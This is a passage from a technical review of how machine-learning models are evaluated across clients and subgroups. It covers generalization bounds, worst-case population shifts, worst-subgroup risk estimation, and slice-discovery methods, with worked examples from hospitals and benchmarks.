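$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,I_{\text{clients}}}{K}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,I_{\text{examples}}}{Kn}}$$

$I_{\text{clients}}$ measures how much the trained model reveals about which clients took part, and $I_{\text{examples}}$ measures how much it reveals about which of their examples it learned from. The part containing $I_{\text{clients}}$ limits the participation gap, and the part containing $I_{\text{examples}}$ limits the out-of-sample gap. If the information terms stay constant, more examples per client reduce only the out-of-sample part, while more clients reduce both. The participation part disappears when all clients share one distribution.

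However, the information terms may not stay constant. If the model can be used to identify exactly which clients took part, $I_{\text{clients}}$ grows in proportion to *K* and the participation part is about 1.18, which is higher than any possible loss. The formula is more informative for models trained under differential privacy, which formally limits how much can be learned from a model about any contributor. If it is hard to tell from the model who took part, the model can't perform much better for participants than for others.

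Some systems give each client its own version of the model. Scott's thesis describes one in which a central network generates a model for a new client from a summary of some of that client's data, with no further training. The thesis proves a bound on the expected loss for future clients. Again, one term shrinks as the number of clients grows, and another shrinks as the total number of examples grows. The proof assumes that future clients come from the same population as the training clients.

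New clients can also disrupt a personalised system during training. In *pMixFed*, Saadati, Rostami and Amini (2025) report that the accuracy of FedAlt dropped when five new clients joined in the tenth round. FedAlt is a method in which clients share some layers of a neural network and keep others private. Gradually blending the shared layers with each client's own, the technique the paper promotes, reduced the drop. The evidence is a single training curve.

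Training on more clients can't help when clients disagree about the right answer. Suppose half of all users consider a sentence offensive 90% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. A model given only the sentence will be wrong half the time, whichever answer it gives. If it is also told which half the user belongs to, its error rate falls to 10%. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single pooled model is suboptimal in such cases, and that the loss depends on how often and how confidently a better-informed model would disagree with it. A test on held-out clients would show the pooled model's 50% error rate, but not that information about the user would lower it.

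### A guarantee for the same population

A score on 100 held-out clients estimates the average for the population they came from. Someone deciding whether to release a model may also want an upper limit on the share of clients it will serve badly. Najafi and colleagues derive one from the *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality*, a 1956 result about how far a sample's distribution can be from its population's.

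Let $p(\lambda)$ be the share of the population with a client risk of at least λ, and $\hat p(\lambda)$ the same share among *K* randomly chosen clients. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\left|p(\lambda)-\hat p(\lambda)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2K}}\quad\text{for every }\lambda$$

The inequality holds for any distribution and for every threshold λ at once, so an evaluator can choose λ after seeing the results. At 95% confidence, the margin is 6 percentage points with 500 clients and 25 points with 30 clients.

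These margins assume that the evaluator knows each client's risk exactly. In practice there is only a measured loss $\hat R_c$ from $n_c$ test items, so Najafi and colleagues also allow for error in each client's score. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every λ,

$$p(\lambda)\le\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\!\left[\hat R_c\ge\lambda-\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{K+1}{\delta}}{2n_c}}\right]+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{2(K+1)}{\delta}}{2K}}$$

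The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the clients that meet the condition. The logarithms contain *K* + 1 because the proof combines *K* + 1 statements, one about the sample of clients and one about each client's score. Each statement fails with probability at most δ/(*K* + 1), so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ.

Suppose an evaluator tests 500 clients on 500 items each and wants to know what share of the client population has an error rate of at least 30%. At 95% confidence, the threshold drops by 9.6 percentage points, so the evaluator counts the tested clients with a measured error rate of at least 20.4%. If 4% of the tested clients meet that threshold, the theorem adds 10 percentage points, so at most 14% of the population has an error rate of at least 30%.

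With 30 hospitals and 100 cases each, the threshold loosens by 0.18 and the share by 0.34. Even if all 30 hospitals had measured error rates below 12%, the theorem would guarantee only that no more than 34% of hospitals have an error rate of 30% or higher, which is almost useless to a regulator.

The theorem is so cautious partly because it covers all thresholds at once. If the evaluator fixes one threshold in advance and none of the 30 hospitals exceeds it, a standard calculation limits the share of the population above it to 9.5% at 95% confidence, ignoring errors in the hospitals' own scores. An even simpler bound applies to the next hospital alone. If it comes from the same population and takes an equally long test, the chance that it scores worse than all 30 is at most 1 in 31. This chance is an average over possible samples of 30 hospitals, so it is weaker than a 95% guarantee about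 the particular 30 tested.

All these calculations require the tested clients to be a random sample. Hospitals that volunteer for a study may have newer equipment or more staff than those that don't, and no formula based on the volunteers' scores can correct for this. The theorem also requires the model to be fixed before the evaluator picks the clients. If the model was trained on data from the same clients, testing it on new examples from them will still overstate its performance on other clients, because of the participation gap.

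### More clients or more data per client?

The two margins in the theorem depend on different quantities. More items per client tighten the threshold, and more clients tighten the share.

| Clients | Items per client | Threshold loosens by | Share loosens by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,500 | 100 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

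Testing a hundred times as many cases from each of the 30 hospitals would not make the estimated share any more precise. The last three rows all use 250,000 items. Taking 500 items from each of 500 clients gives balanced margins, while taking 100 from each of 2,500 clients gives a precise share for a very imprecise threshold. An evaluator therefore needs many clients, and a reasonable number of items from each, to put a limit on how many clients a model fails.

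For estimating the average error rate, adding clients is nearly always better than adding items per client. Suppose clients' true error rates have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points. With 30 clients and 100 items each, the client-averaged score has a standard error of 1.1 points. Using ten times as many items per client reduces it to 0.9 points, while using ten times as many clients reduces it to 0.3. Individual clients' scores are noisier when each has few items, but this noise largely cancels out in the average.

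Practical constraints can reverse this advice. Recruiting another hospital may take months of legal work, while getting another thousand records from a participating hospital may take little effort. But those extra records only make the results for that hospital more precise.

### When the mix of clients changes

The guarantees so far cover only new clients from the same population as those tested. Najafi and colleagues give the example of a developer who can test an app only on users in Hong Kong but wants to release it in New York. Such a change in the population that clients come from is called a *meta-distributional shift*. Test results from the old population imply nothing about the new one unless there is some limit on how much the two differ.

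One possible limit assumes that the new population contains the same kinds of client in different proportions. Each tested client *c* gets a weight $w_c$, which is 2 if clients like it are twice as common in the new population. An *f-divergence* measures how far the weights are from 1, using a convex function *f* with *f*(1) = 0. The evaluator chooses a radius ε, the largest divergence to guard against, and finds the worst weights within it:

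$$\max_{w}\ \frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}w_c\hat R_c\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}w_c=1,\quad \frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}f(w_c)\le\varepsilon,\quad 0\le w_c\le\Lambda$$

Λ is a cap on any single weight. Because the clients are a sample, the full version loosens the first two constraints slightly and adds a margin for sampling error to the result. The problem is convex, so a computer can solve it efficiently. Each client only has to report its ordinary loss once. The tail average is also a worst case over weights, but it limits only how large each weight can be, not how far the weights are from 1 overall.

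With the *chi-square divergence*, $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, the solution is often simple enough to work out by hand. Let *m* be the mean client risk and *s* its standard deviation across clients, and ignore the sampling margins and the cap. Since the weights average 1, the new mean is *m* plus the covariance between weights and risks. The standard deviation of the weights is at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so this covariance can't exceed $\sqrt\varepsilon\,s$. The worst case is

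$$m+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,s,\qquad\text{with weights}\quad w_c=1+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\frac{R_c-m}{s}$$

as long as no weight is negative. For a mean error rate of 8%, a spread of 6 points and a radius of 0.5, this is 8 + 0.707 × 6, or 12.2%. Clients with an error rate of 20% count 2.4 times as much as before, and clients with an error rate of 2% count 0.3 times as much. If every client had the same error rate, the spread would be zero and no reweighting could make the average worse.

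A radius of 0.5 is easier to understand as a change in the mix of clients. If a kind of client makes up a share *p* of the old population and *q* of the new one, and nothing else changes, the chi-square divergence is $(q-p)^2/(p(1-p))$. A radius of 0.5 therefore allows a group to grow from 20% of clients to 48%, or from 5% to 20%. If 5% of the tested clients are badly served, up to 20% of the new population could be. Najafi and colleagues also prove a bound for the share of badly served clients, again for all thresholds at once.

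The calculation also needs the true spread between clients, with sampling noise removed. If each client in the example had only 20 test items, the raw scores would have a spread of about 8.4 points, and the calculated worst case would be 14.0%.

### When new kinds of client appear

Reweighting can't represent a kind of client that never appeared in the test. For such clients, Najafi and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average change needed to turn one distribution into another. The evaluator first chooses how to measure a change to a single example, for instance by how much its pixels change. This gives a distance between two clients' local distributions, and averaging over clients gives a distance between two populations.

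The evaluator again chooses a radius ε, which now acts as a budget. The server assigns each client *c* a share of it, $\rho_c$, and the client works out the highest loss the model could have if its data shifted by that amount. The server then looks for the most damaging allocation:

$$\max_{\rho_1,\dots,\rho_K}\ \frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\hat R_c(\rho_c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\rho_c\le\varepsilon$$

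As before, the full version includes small allowances for sampling. Suppose two clients have error rates of 5% and 10%, and each unit of shift adds one point to the first rate and four points to the second. If the average shift is limited to one unit per client, the worst allocation applies both units to the second client. This raises its error rate to 18% and the mean from 7.5% to 11.5%.

In practice the server has no advance information about how fast each client's loss would rise, so it picks a target for the mean loss, checks whether any allocation can reach it, and raises or lowers the target until the answer is precise enough. This requires querying the clients repeatedly with different budgets, but the clients don't have to share their examples.

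The clients' part is harder because each must find the most damaging change to its data. With a neural network, a client can do this efficiently only when the loss is smooth and the shift is not too large. If its search stops at a less damaging change, the loss it reports is too low and the guarantee may fail.

Pixel distance may also be a poor measure of how much two populations differ. A photograph taken with a different camera can differ in nearly every pixel and still be easy to classify, while a small tumour changes few pixels but may matter a great deal.

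### Experiments with simulated clients

Najafi and colleagues tested their bounds on 1,000 simulated clients with 1,000 images each, using CIFAR-10, ImageNet, EMNIST and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They gave each client its own random distortion of the images, its own label mix, or both. For the case without a shift, they calculated the bound from some of the clients and found that it held for others. The main text reports 500 tested and 500 unseen clients, but the appendix reports 100 and 400. The margin on the share would be about 10 points with 500 tested clients and 20 with 100.

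To test reweighting, they made versions of the CIFAR-10 images at eight resolutions and created two populations. Low-resolution images made up roughly 40% of the first and 60% of the second. In another test, the populations differed in how colourful the images were. The worst-case bounds from the first population held in the second and were close to the actual results, for both the chi-square divergence and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common choice.

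Both populations contained the same resolutions in different proportions, as the reweighting theorem requires. In a real release, the new population may also contain images from devices that nobody tested. The researchers could check their bounds because they had data from the second population. A developer with such data can measure the model's performance directly. Without it, the developer has to assume a radius, the largest shift the guarantee covers, and the guarantee doesn't apply if the true shift is larger.

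The Wasserstein bounds also held in the experiments. The theorem covers only the mean loss, so a population within the radius could have an acceptable mean and still contain many badly served clients. Najafi and colleagues tried extending the method to bound the share of badly served clients. Their results were consistent with such a bound, but they have not proved it.

They prove that their bounds are as tight as possible when there are very many clients, each with very many items. Some population within the radius would then be as bad as the bound allows, though the actual new population could be much better.

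None of these experiments used naturally occurring clients. Random distortions and label mixes are convenient for checking a theorem, but the participation gap on the EMNIST digits disappeared when clients differed only in their labels. The simulations don't show how large a radius would cover a real difference, such as that between hospitals in two countries.

### Reweighting to a known population

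Often a developer knows something about the new population, such as how many of its hospitals are rural. The developer can then use the actual weights instead of searching for the worst ones. If a kind of client *g* makes up a share $q_g$ of the new population and has a mean client risk of $\bar R_g$ in the test, the estimate is

$$\sum_g q_g\,\bar R_g$$

Suppose a developer has tested a model at 80 urban hospitals, where its mean error rate is 6%, and at 20 rural ones, where it is 16%. The overall mean is 8%. If 48% of the hospitals in another country are rural, the reweighted estimate for that country is 0.52 × 6 + 0.48 × 16, or 10.8%.

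This shift has a chi-square divergence of 0.49, within the radius of 0.5 used earlier. If the overall spread is again 6 points, the worst case within that radius is 12.2%. It is higher than 10.8% because it also allows for the new country having more of the worst hospitals within each type. The reweighted estimate assumes that rural hospitals in the two countries are alike.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Each rural hospital counts 2.4 times as much as before and each urban one 0.65 times, so the 100 hospitals provide about as much information as 67 equally weighted ones. In general, the effective number of clients is *K* divided by one plus the chi-square divergence. If only two of the tested hospitals were rural, the estimate's accuracy would depend almost entirely on how typical those two were.

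The developer must also know which characteristics matter. The first version of Epic's sepsis model did worse at hospitals with sicker patients, so adjusting for location alone could miss the cause of its failures. In the satellite benchmark, reweighting the results from the training years by region would have predicted almost no change, because the later drop in accuracy happened within Africa.

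### Testing the model at the new site

A hospital can avoid these assumptions by testing the model on its own patients before relying on it, because the result doesn't depend on how similar the hospital is to any other. With 500 local cases and an 8% error rate, the 95% interval extends about 2.4 percentage points either side, far narrower than any of the general guarantees for 30 hospitals.

A hospital needs many more patients to test a model for a rare condition. At MetroHealth, one of the sites in the sepsis study, patients had sepsis in 2.2% of visits. The hospital would need about 4,500 visits to collect 100 cases, and an estimate that the model catches 60% of cases would still be uncertain by nearly 10 points either way. Local tests can be worth this effort because the right alarm threshold for the sepsis model differed so much between sites.

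A local test also goes out of date when patients, equipment or record-keeping change, so the hospital should repeat it. Suppose it checks 500 new cases every month and raises an alarm when the error rate among them is above 10%. If the true rate rises from 8% to 12%, the next check has a 92% chance of detecting it. If the true rate stays at 8%, the chance of a false alarm is about 5% each month and 46% over a year. Raising the threshold to about 11% reduces the yearly chance of a false alarm to around 6%, but the chance of detecting the rise is then 73% in the first month and about 92% within two months.

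For repeated checks, someone has to keep establishing the right answers, which is expensive if a specialist must review each scan. The hospital also can't run the first check until it has the software and enough cases, so that check can't help a regulator who must decide beforehand whether to approve a product for hospitals in general. A practical approach is for the hospital to use reweighted results from other hospitals to decide whether to install the model, then run it without showing doctors its output until the local results are in.

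For many clients, local testing isn't feasible. For a phone user with 20 test items and an error rate of 8%, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, and few people would label their own typing errors every month. The developer can test users with similar devices or languages as a group, but a user who differs from the rest of the group may still be badly served without anyone noticing.

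## How can a failing group be found when nobody has labelled it?

An evaluator can only compare groups that someone has recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes cases where a single label covers several kinds of patient and the model does worse on one of them. The label "lung cancer", for instance, covers solid and less dense tumours, some in the centre of the lung and some at its edges. The paper found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. It measured this *hidden stratification* in three ways: having experts label every subtype, having them look for patterns in the model's errors, and using an algorithm to search for subtypes. The first two take specialists a lot of time, so researchers have since worked mostly on the third.

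### The worst group of a given size

Many test sets record attributes of each case, such as a patient's age and diagnoses, but nobody knows which combinations matter. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li and colleagues estimate the highest mean loss of any group that makes up at least a share α of the cases. The evaluator chooses the attributes and α, but doesn't have to list the groups.

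This worst mean loss is a tail average, the mean over the worst-served fraction α. It applies to the loss expected for each combination of attributes *z*:

$$\mu(z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(h(x),y)\mid z\right]$$

A test doesn't measure μ(*z*) directly, because it gives only one loss per case, and that loss is partly due to chance. The tail average of the individual losses would be misleading. If a model had a 10% chance of error on every patient, the worst tenth of the losses would all be errors, even though the model performed equally well for every kind of patient.

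Li and colleagues therefore split the test data. On one part, they train a second model to predict the loss from the attributes. On the other, they take the tail average of the predicted losses $\hat\mu(z_i)$ and correct it for prediction error:

$$\hat T_\alpha=T_\alpha(\hat\mu)+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i\in W}\left(\ell_i-\hat\mu(z_i)\right)$$

Here $T_\alpha(\hat\mu)$ is the tail average of the predictions, *n* is the number of cases in the second part, $\ell_i$ is the actual loss on case *i*, and *W* is the set of cases with the highest predicted losses, about αn of them. The two parts then swap roles, and the final estimate is the average of the two results.

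Suppose the second part has 1,000 cases and α is 20%. The 200 cases with the highest predicted losses have a mean prediction of 30%, but the model gets only 52 of them wrong, or 26%. The correction is therefore −4 points, which lowers the estimate from 30% to 26%. When *W* contains exactly a fraction α of the cases, the corrected estimate is the actual mean loss among the cases selected by the second model.

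The estimate tends to be too low because the 200 cases form one group of the required size, and their mean loss can't exceed that of the worst such group. If the second model predicts losses poorly, it picks the wrong cases, and the true worst-case loss is higher than the estimate. A reassuring result may therefore only mean that the second model was weak. Small groups are also harder to assess, since the limits that Li and colleagues prove on the estimation error grow in proportion to 1/α.

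As with known client losses, the evaluator can instead set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest share α at which the worst-case loss stays within that limit. Li and colleagues call this share the *certificate of robustness*. A smaller certificate is better. A model with a certificate of 60% may be failing a group that contains more than half of all cases.

The certificate is an estimate, not a guarantee, and it covers only groups defined by the chosen attributes. If one scanner produces bad images and nobody recorded which patients it scanned, those patients are spread across many combinations of age and diagnosis, where other patients' results dilute theirs. Adding attributes reduces the risk of missing such a group but makes the losses harder to predict.

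### Warfarin doses and satellite images

The right dose of warfarin can differ tenfold between patients. Li and colleagues compared four models for predicting it, from linear regression to random forests, on the records of 4,788 patients. They used every recorded feature to define groups, including genetic markers and existing illnesses. They looked at groups as small as 5% of patients, the size of the rarest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

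All four models had a much higher loss on the worst 5% of patients, up to six times the average. The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose, so the typical error on that scale was up to about 2.4 times as large. Linear regression did about as well as the other models on these patients, so concern for them was no reason to choose a more complex model. However, the worst 5% is only about 240 people, and the published error bars come from repeated runs on the same records, so they don't show how much the result would vary with new patients.

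The second experiment used the WILDS satellite images, on which models lost accuracy in later years, especially in Africa. Li and colleagues compared three models pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with one based on CLIP, which was pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text. All four models had nearly the same average accuracy on images from the training years.

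| Model | Accuracy, training years | Average loss, training years | Accuracy, later years | Average loss, later years | Accuracy in Africa, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% |

The researchers then estimated the worst-case loss using only images from the training years and attributes such as location and cloud cover. The CLIP-based model did substantially better than the others, and its lead grew as the groups became smaller. It also performed best on the later images. A developer who chose by average loss would have picked the DenseNet trained with IRM, which had the lowest accuracy on the later images.

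This is encouraging because a table of results by region from the training years would have shown no problem in Africa. But the evidence covers only one dataset and four models. Li and colleagues also included the CLIP-based model because earlier work had found it unusually robust, so their prediction wasn't blind.

### Turning the worst cases into named groups

A hospital needs to know which patients the worst-case loss concerns, as well as how large it is. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, add a step that describes those patients. For their demonstration, they built a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, imitating a system in use at 19 hospitals. They tested it using 60,998 stays at five hospitals and 91 attributes, mostly other illnesses.

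The model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who doesn't, was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5% of cases. The researchers set a minimum of 0.944, the score of a simpler model, and the worst 10% fell below it. They then trained a rule-learning program to tell those cases from the rest using at most three attributes at a time. It produced 13 groups. One was patients with both anaemia and lung disease, for whom the AUROC was 0.81. Nine of the 13 combined several attributes, so a table that split patients by one attribute at a time would have missed them.

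A search of all 34,716 groups defined by one or two attributes flagged 748, including all 13. The shorter list is easier to act on, though its groups still overlap heavily. For example, three of them involve acute respiratory failure. A group's AUROC can also be low simply because everyone in it is seriously ill and hard to rank. At least part of the gap was correctable in the group with anaemia and lung disease, where adding training data from similar patients raised the AUROC.

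### Accuracy on the line

When a developer ranks many models by accuracy on familiar data and then tests them at a new hospital, the ranking often stays much the same. If each model's two accuracies are plotted against each other, on a scale stretched near 0% and 100%, the points lie close to a rising line. Researchers call this pattern *accuracy on the line*. It suggests that a developer can choose a model by its accuracy on familiar data and expect it to be among the best in new settings.

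Many researchers have also taken the pattern as evidence that models rarely depend on *spurious correlations*, which help on familiar data but mislead on new data. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives the example of a model that associates an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays with a disease. The model could miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking.

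An average over the new data can hide such failures. In this invented example, the shortcut misleads models on 40% of the new cases:

| | Familiar data | New data, ordinary cases (60%) | New data, misleading cases (40%) | New data, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 80% | 75% | 50% | 65% |
| Model F | 90% | 90% | 40% | 70% |

F is more accurate on the original data and on the new data overall, but less accurate on two-fifths of the new data. If we plotted many such models' accuracy on the new data against their accuracy on the original data, the points would lie on a rising line overall but on a falling line for the misleading cases.

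Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for failing examples without knowing what they have in common. Their method, OODSelect, starts with between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, all trained on the same data but with different designs and settings. It records whether each model is right on each new example. It then searches for a subset of *S* new examples on which the models that are more accurate on data like their training data tend to be less accurate.

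There are far too many subsets to try them all, so each example *j* gets a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and a computer adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}\left(A,\,B(s)\right)+\lambda\left(S-\sum_j s_j\right)^2$$

*A* lists the models' accuracies on familiar data, and *B*(*s*) lists their accuracies on the weighted new examples. The correlation between them is 1 for a perfect rising line and −1 for a perfect falling one. The second term, whose strength is λ, keeps the subset close to the chosen size.

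Salaudeen and colleagues repeated this for many subset sizes and counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table gives the largest subset with a reversal for each dataset. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't distort it.

| New data | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
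|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs of objects | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife camera images | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
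| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The evidence is strongest for the online comments and the chest X-rays. The largest X-ray subset is close to the limit, but with 50,000 X-rays the correlation was −0.83. Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for rank correlations. But the rank correlation is positive at hospital 5 and for the sketches, so the reversal in those two cases depends on which type of correlation is used.

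The size of a subset also overstates the number of examples on which better models do worse, because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not by how much. If better models do worse on 100 examples and every model is right on another 1,000, the combined 1,100 still show a negative correlation. MIT EECS quotes one of the researchers saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations support only the weaker claim that models with higher accuracy on the original data tend to have lower average accuracy across these subsets.

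### What the reversed X-rays have in common

For the X-rays, the familiar data came from four public collections and the new data from a fifth, recorded at a different institution. The models had to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. The share of X-rays without an abnormality was almost the same in the selected subset (39%) as in the whole collection (38%), so a different mix of answers can't explain the reversal. A category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, was more common in the subset (68% against 61%). The mix of sexes, the mix of races and the share of patients with medical devices also differed significantly. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and on those with an enlarged central chest area.

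These differences give doctors something to investigate, but a 7-point difference doesn't define a group they could recognise. The researchers also asked AI models to describe the selected images in the three collections of everyday pictures, but their descriptions, such as "extreme weather conditions", were too inconsistent to rely on.

### Hard cases and wrong labels

A reversal could also come from labelling errors rather than a spurious correlation. If an expert has given an X-ray the wrong label, a model that reads it correctly gets marked as wrong, so better models will score lower on mislabelled cases. Cases that are merely hard shouldn't have this effect, because if every model fails on them, accuracy on those cases is unrelated to accuracy on data like the training data.

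To check, Salaudeen and colleagues built subsets from the examples that models most often got wrong. The correlation was zero for the thousand hardest X-rays, compared with −0.93 for the thousand that OODSelect selected. The difference was less clear for larger subsets, where the hardest 2,500 to 10,000 X-rays had correlations between −0.30 and −0.44. Some of those X-rays may well have wrong labels. But labelling errors are unlikely to explain the result for online comments, where the correlation was 0.98 for the hardest 25,000 and −0.96 for the selected 25,000.

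The researchers also guarded against chance by choosing the examples with one set of models and calculating the correlations with another. The X-ray reversal persisted, though more weakly, when the two sets had entirely different designs. Random subsets of any substantial size had a positive correlation. These checks show that the reversal isn't peculiar to the models used in the search, but the examples stayed the same throughout, so whether it would recur on new X-rays is untested.

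The reversal also didn't extend to vision-language models used without further training, whose correlations on the selected examples ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against taking this as a sign of robustness. Both hospitals' images may be equally new to such models, or the models' training data may have included both.

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the line can be an artefact of averaging over mixed data. OODSelect is a good way to test that claim on a benchmark, but it is of little direct use to a hospital with a single model. It needs hundreds of models and correct labels for the new data, and it produces a list of examples with no rule for recognising others like them.

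### Slice discovery

A *slice* is a subset of test cases that share some feature, and *slice discovery* is the search for slices on which a given model does badly. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early methods searched recorded attributes. Later ones used *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each image or text so that similar items have similar lists. They grouped items with similar lists and looked for groups with many errors.

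*Domino* (2022) uses embeddings from a network trained on images and text together. It groups cases that are alike both in content and in how the model gets them wrong, then names each group with the phrase whose embedding is closest to it. The researchers tested it on 1,235 problems they had built with a known failing slice, using photographs, medical images and time series. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35% of settings.

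Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared newer methods, including their own, *CB-SLICE*. It works on *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then derive the answer from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE changes the predicted concepts one at a time to find which affect the answer most. It then groups the model's errors by these concepts and lists the concepts that best define each group.

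The comparison used four datasets, each with two known failing slices, such as land birds photographed over water. For each slice, the researchers took the best-matching group and counted how many of its ten most typical cases belonged to the slice. The table gives the average share for concept models trained in two stages.

| Method | Birds | Faces | Cats and dogs | Sums of two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
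| CB-SLICE | 78% | 92% | 82% | 95% |
| Domino | 72% | 63% | 70% | 44% |
| GEORGE (clusters within each class) | 22% | 49% | 83% | 17% |
| HiBug2 (combines descriptive tags) | 20% | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| K-means (clusters by similarity only) | 11% | 17% | 21% | 5% |
| Spotlight (looks for dense regions of high loss) | 5% | 0% | 20% | 5% |

CB-SLICE had two advantages over the other methods. It groups only the errors, while they also have to handle cases the model got right. Its list of concepts also included the features that defined the known slices, such as the background of each bird. In a hospital, the cause of a failure may be something nobody thought to put on the list. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do worse when the list is incomplete.

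Judging a method by its ten most typical cases can also make it look better than it is. On the birds, 72% of Domino's top ten belonged to the known slice, but only 17% of its whole group did, compared with 70% of CB-SLICE's whole group. Researchers still tend to report the top cases. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that a method may split one known slice in two or merge it with another, so the share of known slices found depends on what counts as a match.

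### When the description is wrong

A group's description can mislead even when the group is real. For one group of women whom a face model had mistaken for men, the tool Domino gave "man" as the explanation for the errors, and another tool, Bias-to-Text, gave "native". Both tools rely on a separate language-and-image model, so their descriptions may not reflect how the tested model reached its answer.

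Concept models gave more useful explanations in some cases. Models trained on the bird data are known to rely on the background, but the tested model classified about 80% of land birds over water correctly. CB-SLICE traced one group of errors to size. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, and the model misclassified some land birds as medium-sized. CB-SLICE also found a failure that nobody had deliberately introduced, in which the model classified a 3 on the right-hand side as a 2.

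In another approach, people or AI models tag every case with attributes before grouping begins. *FailureAtlas* (2025) calls this "tag-then-slice" and attributes its adoption to the poor coherence of groups based on embeddings. Each group has a readable description from the start, but the search can't find a failure that no tag describes.

Embeddings may also lack the information needed to find a failing group. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages neural networks to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the answer, such as how a machine took the image. If that variation causes errors, clustering the network's own embeddings may not reveal it. Recorded attributes can also miss failures, since *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures don't always match the attributes developers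 have.

People can supply some of the missing information. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, studied errors in detecting toxic comments. A person judges whether selected errors belong to the same slice, and the program mostly selects errors it can classify with the least confidence. On several slices it reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available answers. People had already defined the slices, so the experiment doesn't show whether the program could find an unknown one.

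### Does a search always find a bad group?

If a model served every patient equally well, testing 34,716 groups at the usual 5% significance level would still flag about 1,700 of them by chance. The worst group's measured error rate is also higher than its true rate, because the search picks out groups that happened to have more errors in the test.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a two-step check called JANUS. The evaluator lists yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares error rates with and without each property on half of the data. To find out how large a difference chance can produce, the program shuffles the yes and no labels among the cases to create *decoys*. If there are *L* real properties and *K* decoys, and *R* real properties and *D* decoys have a difference above some threshold, the estimated share of false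 findings is

$$\frac{L}{K}\cdot\frac{D}{R}$$

With 10 properties and 200 decoys, if 6 properties and 4 decoys exceed a threshold, the share is 0.05 × 4 / 6, or about 3%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this share at 10% or less. It then checks the properties that exceed it on the other half of the data, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 points.

The researchers tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, with 160 linked-table questions that they had designed to vary in difficulty. The model was wrong on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five more, four of which also involved long chains.

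On samples from two public benchmarks, the model's overall error rate was 44% for MuSiQue and 51% for LongBench v2. SliceLine, an existing search program, found groups with error rates of up to 57% on MuSiQue and 93% on LongBench v2. JANUS confirmed none of the properties it tested on either benchmark. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, questions dense with names had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the first half of the data but only 5 points lower in the second, so an evaluator with only the first half might have reported the 36-point difference.

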